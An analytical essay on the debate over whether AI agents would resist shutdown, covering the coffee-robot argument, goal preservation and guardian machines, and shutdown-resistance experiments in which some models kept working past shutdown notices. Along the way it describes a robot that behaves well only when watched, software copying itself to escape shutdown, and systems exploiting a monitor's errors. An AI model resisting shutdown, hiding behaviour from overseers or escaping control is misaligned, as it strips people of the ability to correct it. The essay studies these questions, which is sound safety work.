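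Thorstad then argues that if agents really would go to Dreamland, people could remove the danger by telling them about it. If instead a sensible agent would see that one dream is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can conclude little from the fact that the off switch leads to only one state.

This is a strong objection to treating claims about "most reward functions" as forecasts. It doesn't apply to the coffee robot, whose goal is known. Every state in Dreamland is worth zero to that robot because none contains coffee.

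His other main objection is that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the coffee model, these other values are part of the cost c. If harming the owner lowers the robot's score by more than a hundredth of what fetching the coffee adds, then harming the owner to remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown would lower its expected score. Even an agent that pursues power may stop well short of causing a catastrophe.

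Gallow drew a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He wrote that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. He also described an AI told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would only delay the delivery.

Gallow then imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more actions or a series of choices, he found that she leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards having more choices later. He found no bias towards survival. He noted that if Sia is a disruptive newcomer, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life, so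 her preference for certainty could favour shutdown.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reached a different conclusion about survival. An agent that no longer exists can't affect what happens, so it is left with one particular set of chances of different outcomes. If it survives, it can usually get the same chances by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival.

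The disagreement is about whether being off is the same as being on and doing nothing. The two are the same for the coffee robot, since it cares only about the coffee. Gallow allows his agent Sia to care about anything, including how an outcome comes about, so she may want to be off for its own sake. Tarsney admits that his version involves some idealisation, which is reasonable for machines that people build to get things done in the world but less reasonable for agents with completely random desires.

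Tarsney also showed that knowing an agent wants power often isn't enough to predict what it will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should take the first option, which guarantees a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Neither option counts as giving more power for both agents.

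He thinks convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome would serve almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether giving them good ones will be hard.

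*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It derives the incentive from a human veto's ability to stop an agent, whatever the agent is trying to do. It accepts Gallow's point that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The coffee MDP has the same limit, because the risk p determines which way the incentive points, but we also need to know c to predict whether the robot will act on it.

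Sharadin argued in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the coffee example, the natural answer is to raise the probability of getting coffee, but philosophers have proposed other accounts.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose the coffee robot lets its owner change its goal to making tea. It does what the coffee goal requires while it has that goal, and afterwards the goal is gone, so it never fails to take the means to an end it has at the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that this seemed to be a debate over words, because the machines we should fear are those that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. The coffee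 robot is such a machine, because it scores each action by how much coffee will result, and accepting the change means less coffee. The paper's argument is also about goal preservation, not shutdown, so the robot could accept a new goal and still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Trained systems may not pursue their objective

LeCun made his strongest technical point late in the thread, after Russell wrote that his argument covered nearly all AI systems of the time. LeCun replied that engineers train these systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out the task "with no regards to the objective".

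During training, a coffee robot tries many actions, and software adjusts the numbers in its neural network to make the actions that led to coffee more likely. Engineers then usually stop the adjustments and put the robot to work. After that, the robot doesn't need to calculate a score. If it sees someone reach for its off switch, it does whatever the network outputs.

In Russell's example, an optimal policy automatically takes account of a 1 per cent risk of being switched off, but a trained robot has to have learned about that risk. If it practises 100 times, with a 1 per cent chance each time that somebody switches it off, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody ever does. In that case, its training gives it no reason to press the button. If it is switched off once and loses a coffee, the loss is hard to distinguish from ordinary bad luck.

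Russell's claim about the AI systems of 2019 was therefore too broad. Engineers built those systems by optimising an objective, but this doesn't mean that the finished systems were pursuing it. Turner and colleagues noted the same gap, writing that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, although they expected their main conclusions to carry over.

LeCun's conclusion that such systems cannot spontaneously depart from their original behaviour was also too strong. If people often switched the robot off during training and it had a way of blocking them, training would reward the blocking. The finished robot would keep doing so from something like habit, without calculating anything.

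Trained systems can also behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings. In an experiment Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent was not pursuing its training objective, just as LeCun said, but it behaved as though it had picked up a goal nobody had chosen.

This is a problem for LeCun's own position, which relied on designers to put safeguards into the objective. If trained systems don't necessarily pursue their objective, they won't necessarily pursue the safeguards in it either.

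LeCun limited his claim to the systems that existed at the time. He said that programs in games and simple simulations could already invent new strategies for reaching an objective, but that nobody had a good design for a machine that could do so in the real world. Agents built on language models have since weakened that reply. Tarsney describes them as planning how to achieve an objective that a person gives them, carrying out the plan and revising it as results come in. Such an agent pursues an objective while it runs, even though the numbers in its network may be fixed.

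Following an instruction still differs from maximising a score. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives. This is some evidence that language models interpret instructions less literally than the coffee robot does, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave, because answering a hypothetical question has no consequences for the model.

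In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation, each reward function that makes shutdown the best option can then be matched with an equally likely one, with two rewards swapped, that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states, the chance that shutdown is best falls to about one in ten. Thorstad objects that this treats training as though it taught nothing about new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if she has never seen one. This is a good objection, but it supports safety only if training has taught the agent to accept shutdown in similar situations.

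Researchers can test what a trained model does instead of deriving it from theory. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional thesis and looks for it at successive stages of training in OLMo-3, a language model from the institute that Etzioni used to run. Its test has six kinds of task based on the classic list of instrumental goals, and other models score the answers. A high score shows that the model produced that kind of behaviour on the test, but the paper notes that researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it has a goal behind the behaviour.

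## Would safeguards, corrections or guardian machines be enough?

LeCun told Russell that he understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he listed four defences: safeguards in the objective, a way to add new ones when something goes wrong, the physical weakness of any machine, and a second machine built to stop the first. He called the list partial and escalating, so each defence needs to work only if the earlier ones fail.

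### Why would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes. He said such a car would kill people, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build it. Nobody in the thread defended leaving safeguards out. Rossi agreed that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people or prevent its own shutdown without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. But carmakers already know how to make brakes, while Rossi called value alignment a research challenge. She was still more optimistic than Russell, and expected that combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules, would bring a solution closer.

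Richard Mallah, who worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, said sensible people might still get this wrong because there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective. He also cited strong economic pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

Suppose the coffee robot has 100 harmful ways of keeping its owner from the off switch, such as injuring her, locking her in the kitchen or sending her on a false errand. Its designers think of 95 and attach a heavy penalty to each. The penalties remove less than 95 per cent of the danger because the robot looks for the highest score instead of choosing at random. It will use one of the five methods they missed if that raises its score.

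LeCun could reply that the remaining five methods may not be worth using when the risk of shutdown is small. The designers could also penalise anything that makes shutdown less likely, which would cover all 100 methods. But the robot would then lose points for walking faster, since a shorter trip gives the owner less time to press the switch, and the designers would have to write exceptions again.

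The comparison with brakes is also weak because a driver uses one pedal for every hazard, including those the engineers never imagined. A robot's off switch is the closest equivalent to that pedal, while a safeguard term is more like a list of specific hazards to avoid. A car also has no reason to interfere with its brakes, whereas Russell argued that a machine with a goal has a reason to interfere with its off switch.

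When Rossi asked why people would build machines that don't share their values, Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." One of his examples was from 2015, when Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and his friend as gorillas. Russell blamed the practice of minimising the total number of errors, which counts this label as no worse than mistaking one breed of terrier for another.

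The example shows that capable engineers like Google's can leave something important out of an objective. It doesn't show that they would be equally careless with a machine they knew to be dangerous. But LeCun agreed that "designing good objectives is hard", so his case depended less on getting the objective right than on being able to fix it.

### What did Facebook's change of objective prove?

LeCun wanted a mechanism for changing objectives quickly when problems appear, and gave his employer, Facebook, as an example. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts that came directly from publishers.

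Russell replied that this proved his point ("QED"). He said Facebook had stopped optimizing for clicks because they were the wrong objective, and that it had given this objective to a system that was not very smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

Russell wrote that LeCun thought people would have to be "extremely stupid" to give a super-powerful machine the wrong objective. LeCun had called people "unbelievably stupid" if they gave a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. A company can choose a wrong objective and still have safeguards, so the Facebook story that Russell offered as proof doesn't contradict what LeCun wrote.

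The click-target episode does support Russell's more modest claim that competent companies put wrong objectives into powerful systems, provided that the target was a mistake and the people who chose it were competent. LeCun accepted both points when he called the episode an unremarkable case of correcting bad side effects.

LeCun's reading depends on more assumptions. Facebook had to notice the harm, want to fix it and be able to do so before the damage became too great. The new criteria also had to be better than the old ones, and he gave no evidence that they were. We can safely assume Facebook was able to fix the harm, because a program that ranks posts can't plan to stop engineers from editing it. The example is therefore little help in predicting what would happen with a machine that can make such plans.

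Russell added that one had to assume the feed was still optimising a fixed objective, though he gave no evidence about how it worked after the change. LeCun didn't consider an objective fixed if people could replace it, whereas Russell did if the machine took it as final for as long as it had it. A feed that maximises clicks until Tuesday and friends' posts from Wednesday is updatable in LeCun's sense, but on both days it ignores anything its current objective leaves out.

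### Laws, companies and the climate

LeCun saw Facebook's correction as an example of how people have shaped behavior for thousands of years. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give adults a reason not to steal. Laws also restrain companies and governments, which he described as superhuman entities. He expected AI to be much easier to control than people, companies or governments because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas a law can only change what a person gains or loses by an action.

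LeCun admitted that control over companies and governments "occasionally fails", and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such".

Russell responded with the example of climate change, which many consider an existential or near-existential threat even though nobody designed it. People created companies to maximise profit, and he argued that fossil fuel companies had become superhuman in some relevant ways. They foresaw global warming five decades ago, lost the academic argument, and still ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity. He had just come from a National Academy of Sciences meeting where, he said, the consensus was that systems for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth were too dangerous to develop, for fear that fossil fuel companies would cite them as a reason to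 burn more carbon.

This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim about design if climate change is as grave as those people think. It is less clear how much the example applies to machines. Oil companies had help from voters who wanted cheap petrol and governments that wanted tax revenue, so they did not succeed just by outwitting everybody. A machine would have no customers or voters of its own unless people came to depend on it, as AI companies hope they will.

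LeCun's reading has some support too. Russell himself said that pollution is fairly easy to measure and tax, so people can correct it unless the polluter is too powerful. He thought it much harder to put a price on changes in what people believe and want. He therefore warned against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in products that deal with people. Such a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward, and he wrote that it "will learn how to manipulate the human".

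The fossil fuel example also shows why correction may fail when whatever needs correcting can plan. A company might face a proposed pollution tax that would take $30 million of its profit and has an 80 per cent chance of becoming law. If $5 million of lobbying would cut that chance to 40 per cent, the company would save $12 million on average and come out $7 million ahead. Its aim of making money gives it a reason to oppose the tax, even if it has no hostility to the climate or the government.

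### Would a machine let people change its objective?

A similar objection, based on instrumental convergence, applies to LeCun's whole proposal. An agent that judges the future by its present objective has a reason to stop people from replacing that objective, as Omohundro argued in 2008 using the example of a chess robot.

Suppose a coffee robot expects to deliver 100 coffees, partly because it pushes guests out of its way. Its owner wants to install a new objective that would make it wait for people to pass and deliver only 60. Under its current objective, the update would mean a loss of 40 coffees, so the robot has a reason to prevent it by any method that would lose fewer than 40.

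The robot may not need to resist openly. If the owner watches on only ten of the 100 mornings, the robot can wait on those ten, push guests on the other 90, and lose only four points, for a score of 96. LeCun proposed correcting bad behaviour when it appeared, but this robot has a reason to hide its bad behaviour from anyone who could correct it.

Nobody in the thread argued outright that an AI system would try to keep its goals unchanged. Olds wrote about shutdown and power. Russell cited Omohundro on instrumental goals but didn't mention goal preservation, the most direct answer to LeCun's point about updating objectives. Bengio came closest when he wrote that AI systems might one day surpass people in ways that could "foil our attempts" to set safe objectives. LeCun also touched on the idea. He listed the need for updatable objectives among the points on which he hoped they agreed, and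 said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems whose objectives were badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Objectives could become un-modifiable if a system acted to preserve them.

LeCun's remark that engineers can physically modify a machine's firmware, the basic software in its hardware, is a partial answer. Even if a robot has an incentive to keep its objective, it can't stop a technician who has unplugged it. Its resistance matters only if it can hide what it is doing, influence the people in charge or get out of their reach.

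Designers could also try to remove the robot's reason to resist. If they credit the coffee robot with 40 points when they update it, it expects 100 points either way and has nothing to gain by resisting. Safety researchers call this utility indifference. But the credit has to be exactly right. With 30 points the robot would still do better without the update, and with 50 it would do better by provoking one, for example by knocking over more guests.

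Making the robot uncertain about its objective, as Russell proposes, is another way to remove its reason to resist. This would work here as it does in the off-switch game, and it would fail in the same way if the robot became confident but wrong about the objective.

### Could people simply attack the machine?

LeCun wrote that even the most intelligent machine has to obey physics, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. The attacker doesn't have to be clever, he argued, since a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.

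This is true, and it helps correct the idea that intelligence makes a machine invincible. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity, and somebody can cut the power cable. But the example of viruses also works against him. Smallpox, which has no intelligence, killed people for centuries until they used their own intelligence to eradicate it.

Software doesn't have to stay in one place, which is the bigger difficulty. If a program has copied itself to 20 computers, and people have a 90 per cent chance of finding and disabling each copy, their chance of getting all 20 is only about 12 per cent. People must also realise that something is wrong and be willing to lose whatever else those computers do, which is a much harder decision if a hospital uses the same machines.

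### Police or army?

LeCun's last defence was a second machine "designed solely to neutralize" the first. He said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador's armed protector robots were a similar idea.

Russell called the solution of using defensive robots "frankly terrifying" and added that he supposed the NRA would approve. The National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, maintains that the answer to bad people with guns is good people with guns. Russell didn't elaborate. LeCun couldn't tell whether the remark was meant for him or for Zador. Bengio guessed Russell meant that defensive robots could make things worse, since they would have weapons and might have badly chosen objectives themselves.

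LeCun replied that his guardians would be like the police rather than the army, with jurisdiction over AI systems, not people. That deals with part of the worry. A guardian machine may need no weapons if it can close a program's accounts or cut its network connection. "Terrifying" fairly describes Zador's armed robots, but it exaggerates the danger of a program that can only switch off other programs.

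Designers also have to specify a limited jurisdiction correctly, though. A guardian that acts only against AI systems may still harm patients if it shuts down a suspicious program in a hospital. If the guardian is a machine with the single fixed goal of neutralising rogue AI, Russell's argument applies to it too, because it can't neutralise anything once somebody has switched it off.

Specialised machines can beat more general opponents, but they don't always. A cheap chess computer will beat a person who is better at nearly everything else, and LeCun still uses that example in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) to show the advantages of specialisation. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, while a guardian has to recognise misbehaviour in anything a general machine might do, including fraud, hacking and lying to its supervisors. Its purpose would be narrow, but it would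 need broad knowledge, so it wouldn't have the chess computer's advantage.

An imperfect guardian could still be very useful. The robot with 100 coffees to fetch could expect about 63 points if it left its owner alone. If a guardian stops 99 attacks out of 100 and the robot gets only one try, attacking is worth 1 point, so the robot does better to leave her alone. This assumes that the robot can't tell which attack the guardian would miss. If it can, it will choose that attack, and the guardian's 99 per cent success rate won't protect her.

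### Bengio on critics that make mistakes

Bengio raised a version of this problem after LeCun suggested that guardians could also set objectives. LeCun wrote that if people can build AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its objective, they can build equally powerful AI to set the objective for them, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". Bengio had co-authored the 2014 paper that introduced GANs.

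A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into pictures. The discriminator, D, looks at a picture and gives the probability that it is a real photograph x and not one of the generator's fakes. They compete over one quantity,

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

which the discriminator tries to make as large as possible and the generator as small as possible. When the discriminator learns that the fakes have hands with six fingers, the generator has to start drawing five. In effect, the discriminator sets the generator's objective and keeps raising the standard, and LeCun hoped that one AI could do the same for the behaviour of another.

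Bengio answered that such learned judges tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and train the generator against it, the generator collapses to a single kind of output unless something else rewards variety. For example, a frozen discriminator might give one picture of a tabby cat a 95 per cent chance of being real, and every other picture 90 per cent. The generator then scores highest by producing only that picture, which is not what the engineers wanted.

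He gave a second example from actor-critic learning, where one part of a system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow. Bengio pointed out that the critic's prediction is a baseline, not the objective. If the critic predicts 5 points and the actor earns 7, the action did better than expected. Even if the critic should have predicted 6, the actor still learns that 7 is better than 4, because the error shifts both comparisons equally. But if the actor's objective were to maximize the critic's prediction, it would learn to choose actions that the critic overrates.

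A guardian that approves or rejects plans would face the same difficulty. Suppose it wrongly gives its top rating to one plan in 1,000. A system that considers ten plans has a 1 per cent chance of finding one of these mistakes, while a stronger system that considers 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. The guardian is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger system is more likely to find its errors because it considers more plans.

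LeCun could have replied that the discriminator in a working GAN keeps learning, so it would soon give the repeated tabbies lower scores. This is a fair defence of the analogy, but a discriminator has real photographs to learn from. A guardian would need correct examples of what harms people, including in situations nobody has met before, and supplying them is the value alignment problem that the guardian was supposed to solve. Even if the guardian kept learning, it could correct a mistake only after making it.

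Bengio didn't conclude that guardian machines were hopeless. He said he was not afraid of research challenges, though he could understand why others were worried. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing value alignment, while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's guess, but the difference in how much risk they would accept explains much of the disagreement. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant the death of all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 million lives.

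By the same arithmetic, LeCun's several defences would be much safer than one, but less so if a single cause could defeat them together. If safeguards, updates, physical attack and guardians each had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and failed independently, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. But a machine that was good at hiding its behaviour could defeat most of them at once, because people don't update, attack or report a machine that seems to be working well. Even a 5 per cent chance of such a machine would make total failure about 500 times as likely.

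### What if somebody wants a dangerous machine?

Anyone who asks "Why would we be so stupid?" is assuming that careful people will build all the machines. Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous AI, whether by acting stupidly or, more likely, "greedily for their own power". He found this worrying even without superintelligence.

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will omit proper safeguards. If each of 100 developers independently has a 99 per cent chance of including them, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent. An ordinary company with no ill intent could omit them because of the pressure to sell early that Mallah describes.

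Bengio saw this as value misalignment among people. A company's interests may conflict with the common good, as when firms lie to sell cigarettes or oil, and AI could put more power into fewer hands. He suggested fining companies that damage the common good even when they break no specific law, and preventing any person, company or AI from becoming too powerful.

Bengio's worry is as much a problem for Russell as for LeCun. Uncertainty about its objective can make a machine defer to people only if its builder includes that uncertainty, and someone who wants a machine to seize power for him would leave it out along with the safeguards. LeCun's guardian machines handle this problem better than either man's rules for good design, since they wouldn't need the rogue machine's builder to cooperate. LeCun never made that argument, and his reply to Bengio covered laws, police and objectives but not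 greed.

### LeCun's guardrails in 2026

LeCun has since turned his idea of safeguard terms into a design he calls objective-driven AI. In *World Models*, an April lecture, LeCun (2026) said that agents based on language models go straight from a situation to an action, whereas his agents would use a world model to predict the consequences of actions and search for a sequence that achieves their task. Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture, presented such models as crucial to AI that takes safe and meaningful actions.

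In this design, each plan has a task cost, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail costs for anything dangerous along the way. The machine picks the plan with the lowest total. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports two guardrails LeCun gave as examples in August 2025: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

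For example, a robot carrying a knife to the dining table might have two routes. The direct route takes 10 seconds, and the world model predicts a 5 per cent chance of bumping into a child, an accident with a penalty of 1,000 points. Each second adds one point, so the total is 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60. The longer route avoids the child and takes 25 seconds, for a total of 25, so the robot chooses it. If the world model omits the child, the robot calculates a total of only 10 for the direct route and takes that instead. The guardrail is the same in both cases, but it can only respond to harm that the machine foresees.

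World models are not yet good enough to rely on in this way. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) reported that recent papers from LeCun's circle show current models to be brittle.

The design also weakens LeCun's best technical objection from 2019, that AI systems carry out what they have learned without regard to their objective. His new machines would use their objective every time they made a plan. In the lecture he showed how a machine in his New York office might plan a trip to Paris. It would have to go down to the street, find a taxi and get to the airport, all of which are instrumental goals. A machine that can work out that it has to leave the office could presumably also work out that it has to stay switched on, and act on that conclusion unless a guardrail stopped it.

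LeCun does propose such a guardrail in a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. He wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". The two guardrails he considers essential are submission to humans and empathy. If submission works, a robot will let people switch it off. But "submission" is much harder to define than "don't run people over", because the definition must specify whom the machine obeys when two people disagree, and whether obeying includes volunteering information that would lead people to stop it. Submission to an owner also would not protect against the greedy owner Bengio had in mind.

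The design is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's insistence in 2019 that objectives must be updatable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a machine with an "intrinsic cost", which measures immediate discomfort and is "hard-wired and immutable", and a trainable critic, which predicts that cost's future values. Training the critic can make the machine better at predicting discomfort, but doesn't change what counts as discomfort. *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* reproduces a passage from his 2022 paper that rules out even "external modifications" to the intrinsic cost.

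LeCun wanted the machine's objective, its intrinsic cost, to be unalterable so that the machine wouldn't drift into bad behaviour, and fixing it would prevent that. People could still give the machine different tasks, and a manufacturer could presumably build a new version with a different intrinsic cost. But if the designers hard-wired the wrong cost, the machine would be stuck with their mistake, and LeCun had argued in 2019 that designers can't foresee every mistake.

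One of Meta's examples of discomfort is damage to the agent itself. Penalizing damage gives a machine a simple form of self-preservation, which LeCun had said since 2015 there was no reason to build in. The penalty makes sense for an expensive robot, and it needn't make the robot resist being switched off, since that does no damage. But it shows that useful machines may need some of the drives he once thought engineers could leave out.

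He remains confident that people will stay in charge. He told Manyika that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a doctoral student. He also blames this year's incidents with AI agents on bad engineering, telling Forlini that they were "totally preventable". 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports the same view from a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, where he said better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks. This repeats the earlier argument about brakes, except that some AI systems are now in use and their makers did leave out the safeguards.

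### Russell gives up on perfect alignment

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told the technology news site The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, as InternetUA reported on 7 October, he said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to think the only solution was a machine that matched them perfectly and knew exactly what they wanted, which he called an unattainable goal.

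Russell's position has changed less than the headline suggests. He wrote to Rossi in 2019 that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine. He has now given up a slogan that many people understood differently from him. He also objected to treating alignment as a job that engineers finish once before leaving the system to run by itself, which is close to LeCun's point that objectives need continual correction.

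Russell illustrated the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, so his food and his family turned to gold too. Fixed objectives worked well enough in laboratories, Russell said, where a robot could do little more than go to the lift, greet a visitor and bring her back, and its designers could foresee most of what might go wrong. They can't do that for a system with many more abilities operating in the outside world.

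Russell's alternative is still a machine that is uncertain about its objective. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that this uncertainty would make machines more robust, controllable and deferential. He expects it to give machines a reason to accept correction, whereas LeCun relies on guardrails that they can't change. The most capable agents of 2026 are language models built on neither plan. LeCun has criticized how their makers try to make them safe. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said AI should be safe "by design not by fine-tuning" (extra training after the main training).

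When discussing what governments should do, LeCun and Russell now both compare AI to aircraft. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Russell told The Information that AI models, like passenger aircraft, should need a government safety certificate before anyone may use them. Both also opposed AI companies' calls to slow development. Russell did so because he wanted compulsory certification instead, and LeCun because he thinks AI will advance gradually and can't suddenly produce a machine that rules humanity.

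Aviation became safe in roughly the way LeCun described in 2019, when he recalled that early jetliners had lost their wings. Investigators studied the wreckage, and engineers corrected the design. That worked because each crash left plenty of people alive to learn from it, and because aircraft have no goals that could lead them to hide cracks in their wings from inspectors.

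## What have AI systems done since, and has anyone changed their mind?

In the 2019 thread, the participants argued about machines that nobody had built. Since then, researchers have given language models simple jobs, told them they were about to be shut down or replaced, and recorded what happened.

Russell's and LeCun's arguments lead to different expectations about language models, though neither man made forecasts about them. If Russell is right, a system with a task will sometimes act against shutdown without anyone telling it to, because shutdown would stop it from finishing. The resistance should disappear when the task is done or when staying on no longer helps. If LeCun is right, resistance will appear only where somebody has designed the system or its instructions badly, and people can easily remove it once they notice it.

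Some results would fit both men's views. If a model resisted shutdown until somebody added a clear instruction to allow it, and then never resisted again, Russell would be right that it needed no survival instinct, and LeCun would be right that the fix was easy. Resistance that continued despite clear instructions would count against LeCun. If capable models accepted shutdown even when it ruined their task, and nobody had trained or told them to accept it, that would count against Russell.

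### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, ran the best-known test. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

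Nobody had told these models to protect themselves, so the result is what Russell would expect, but they hadn't been told to accept shutdown either. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, while Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. When they explained that the model should shut down even if this interrupted its work, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

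LeCun could fairly say that an easy fix worked for two of the three. Thorstad adds that the persistent resistance came largely from one of thirteen models, Grok 4, and that other researchers already considered it unusually risky. But xAI is a major developer, and a request that an ordinary user would consider clear did not work on its model.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler explanation than a survival drive. They argued that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the maths and to allow shutdown, and couldn't tell which mattered more.

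They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything except immediate acceptance as a failure, even a harmless attempt to hand in the finished answers first.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
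| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 trials each.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. In a third of the failures without a warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number after a warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, and most players would assume that the real challenge was to get the key without ending the game.

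These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival instinct in those models, since even the threat of being wiped made no difference. They don't undercut Russell's coffee argument, because the models resisted when shutdown would interrupt the task and complied when the task was over, as LeCun himself said a coffee robot would. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to finish the task, so the two teams disagree less than it might seem.

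Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well even in the DeepMind test. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. If people interrupted a million tasks a day, that rate would mean up to about 3,000 failures daily.

The comments under the DeepMind post repeat much of the 2019 debate. One commenter argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence and had given more weight to explicit instructions. He wrote that an instruction about shutdown might stop them resisting it but would not prevent the many other harmful acts that could help with a task. One of the researchers replied that he worried much more about goals that a model keeps from one task to the next. He thought the worst dangers become fairly manageable if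 people can set a model's goals in plain English and add rules that take priority over the task.

That is close to LeCun's belief in safeguards. The commenter's objection resembles Mallah's point that there are too many exceptions to write down. The researcher's answer would be stronger if one general rule, such as obeying the user's intentions, could replace a long list. Asked whether such a rule would have stopped the resistance in this test, he said no, because the user's intentions weren't clear to the model in such a strange situation.

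### Does resistance depend on the task?

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the reason for such behaviour more directly. They gave ten models seven realistic jobs, such as finishing an analysis before the computer running it shut down or keeping a service running on a tight budget. Each job had an approved method and a shortcut, which most of the job's eight versions prohibited. Some shortcuts interfered with a planned shutdown, while others used money or computing time without permission. Each model attempted every version three times, giving 168 trials per model.

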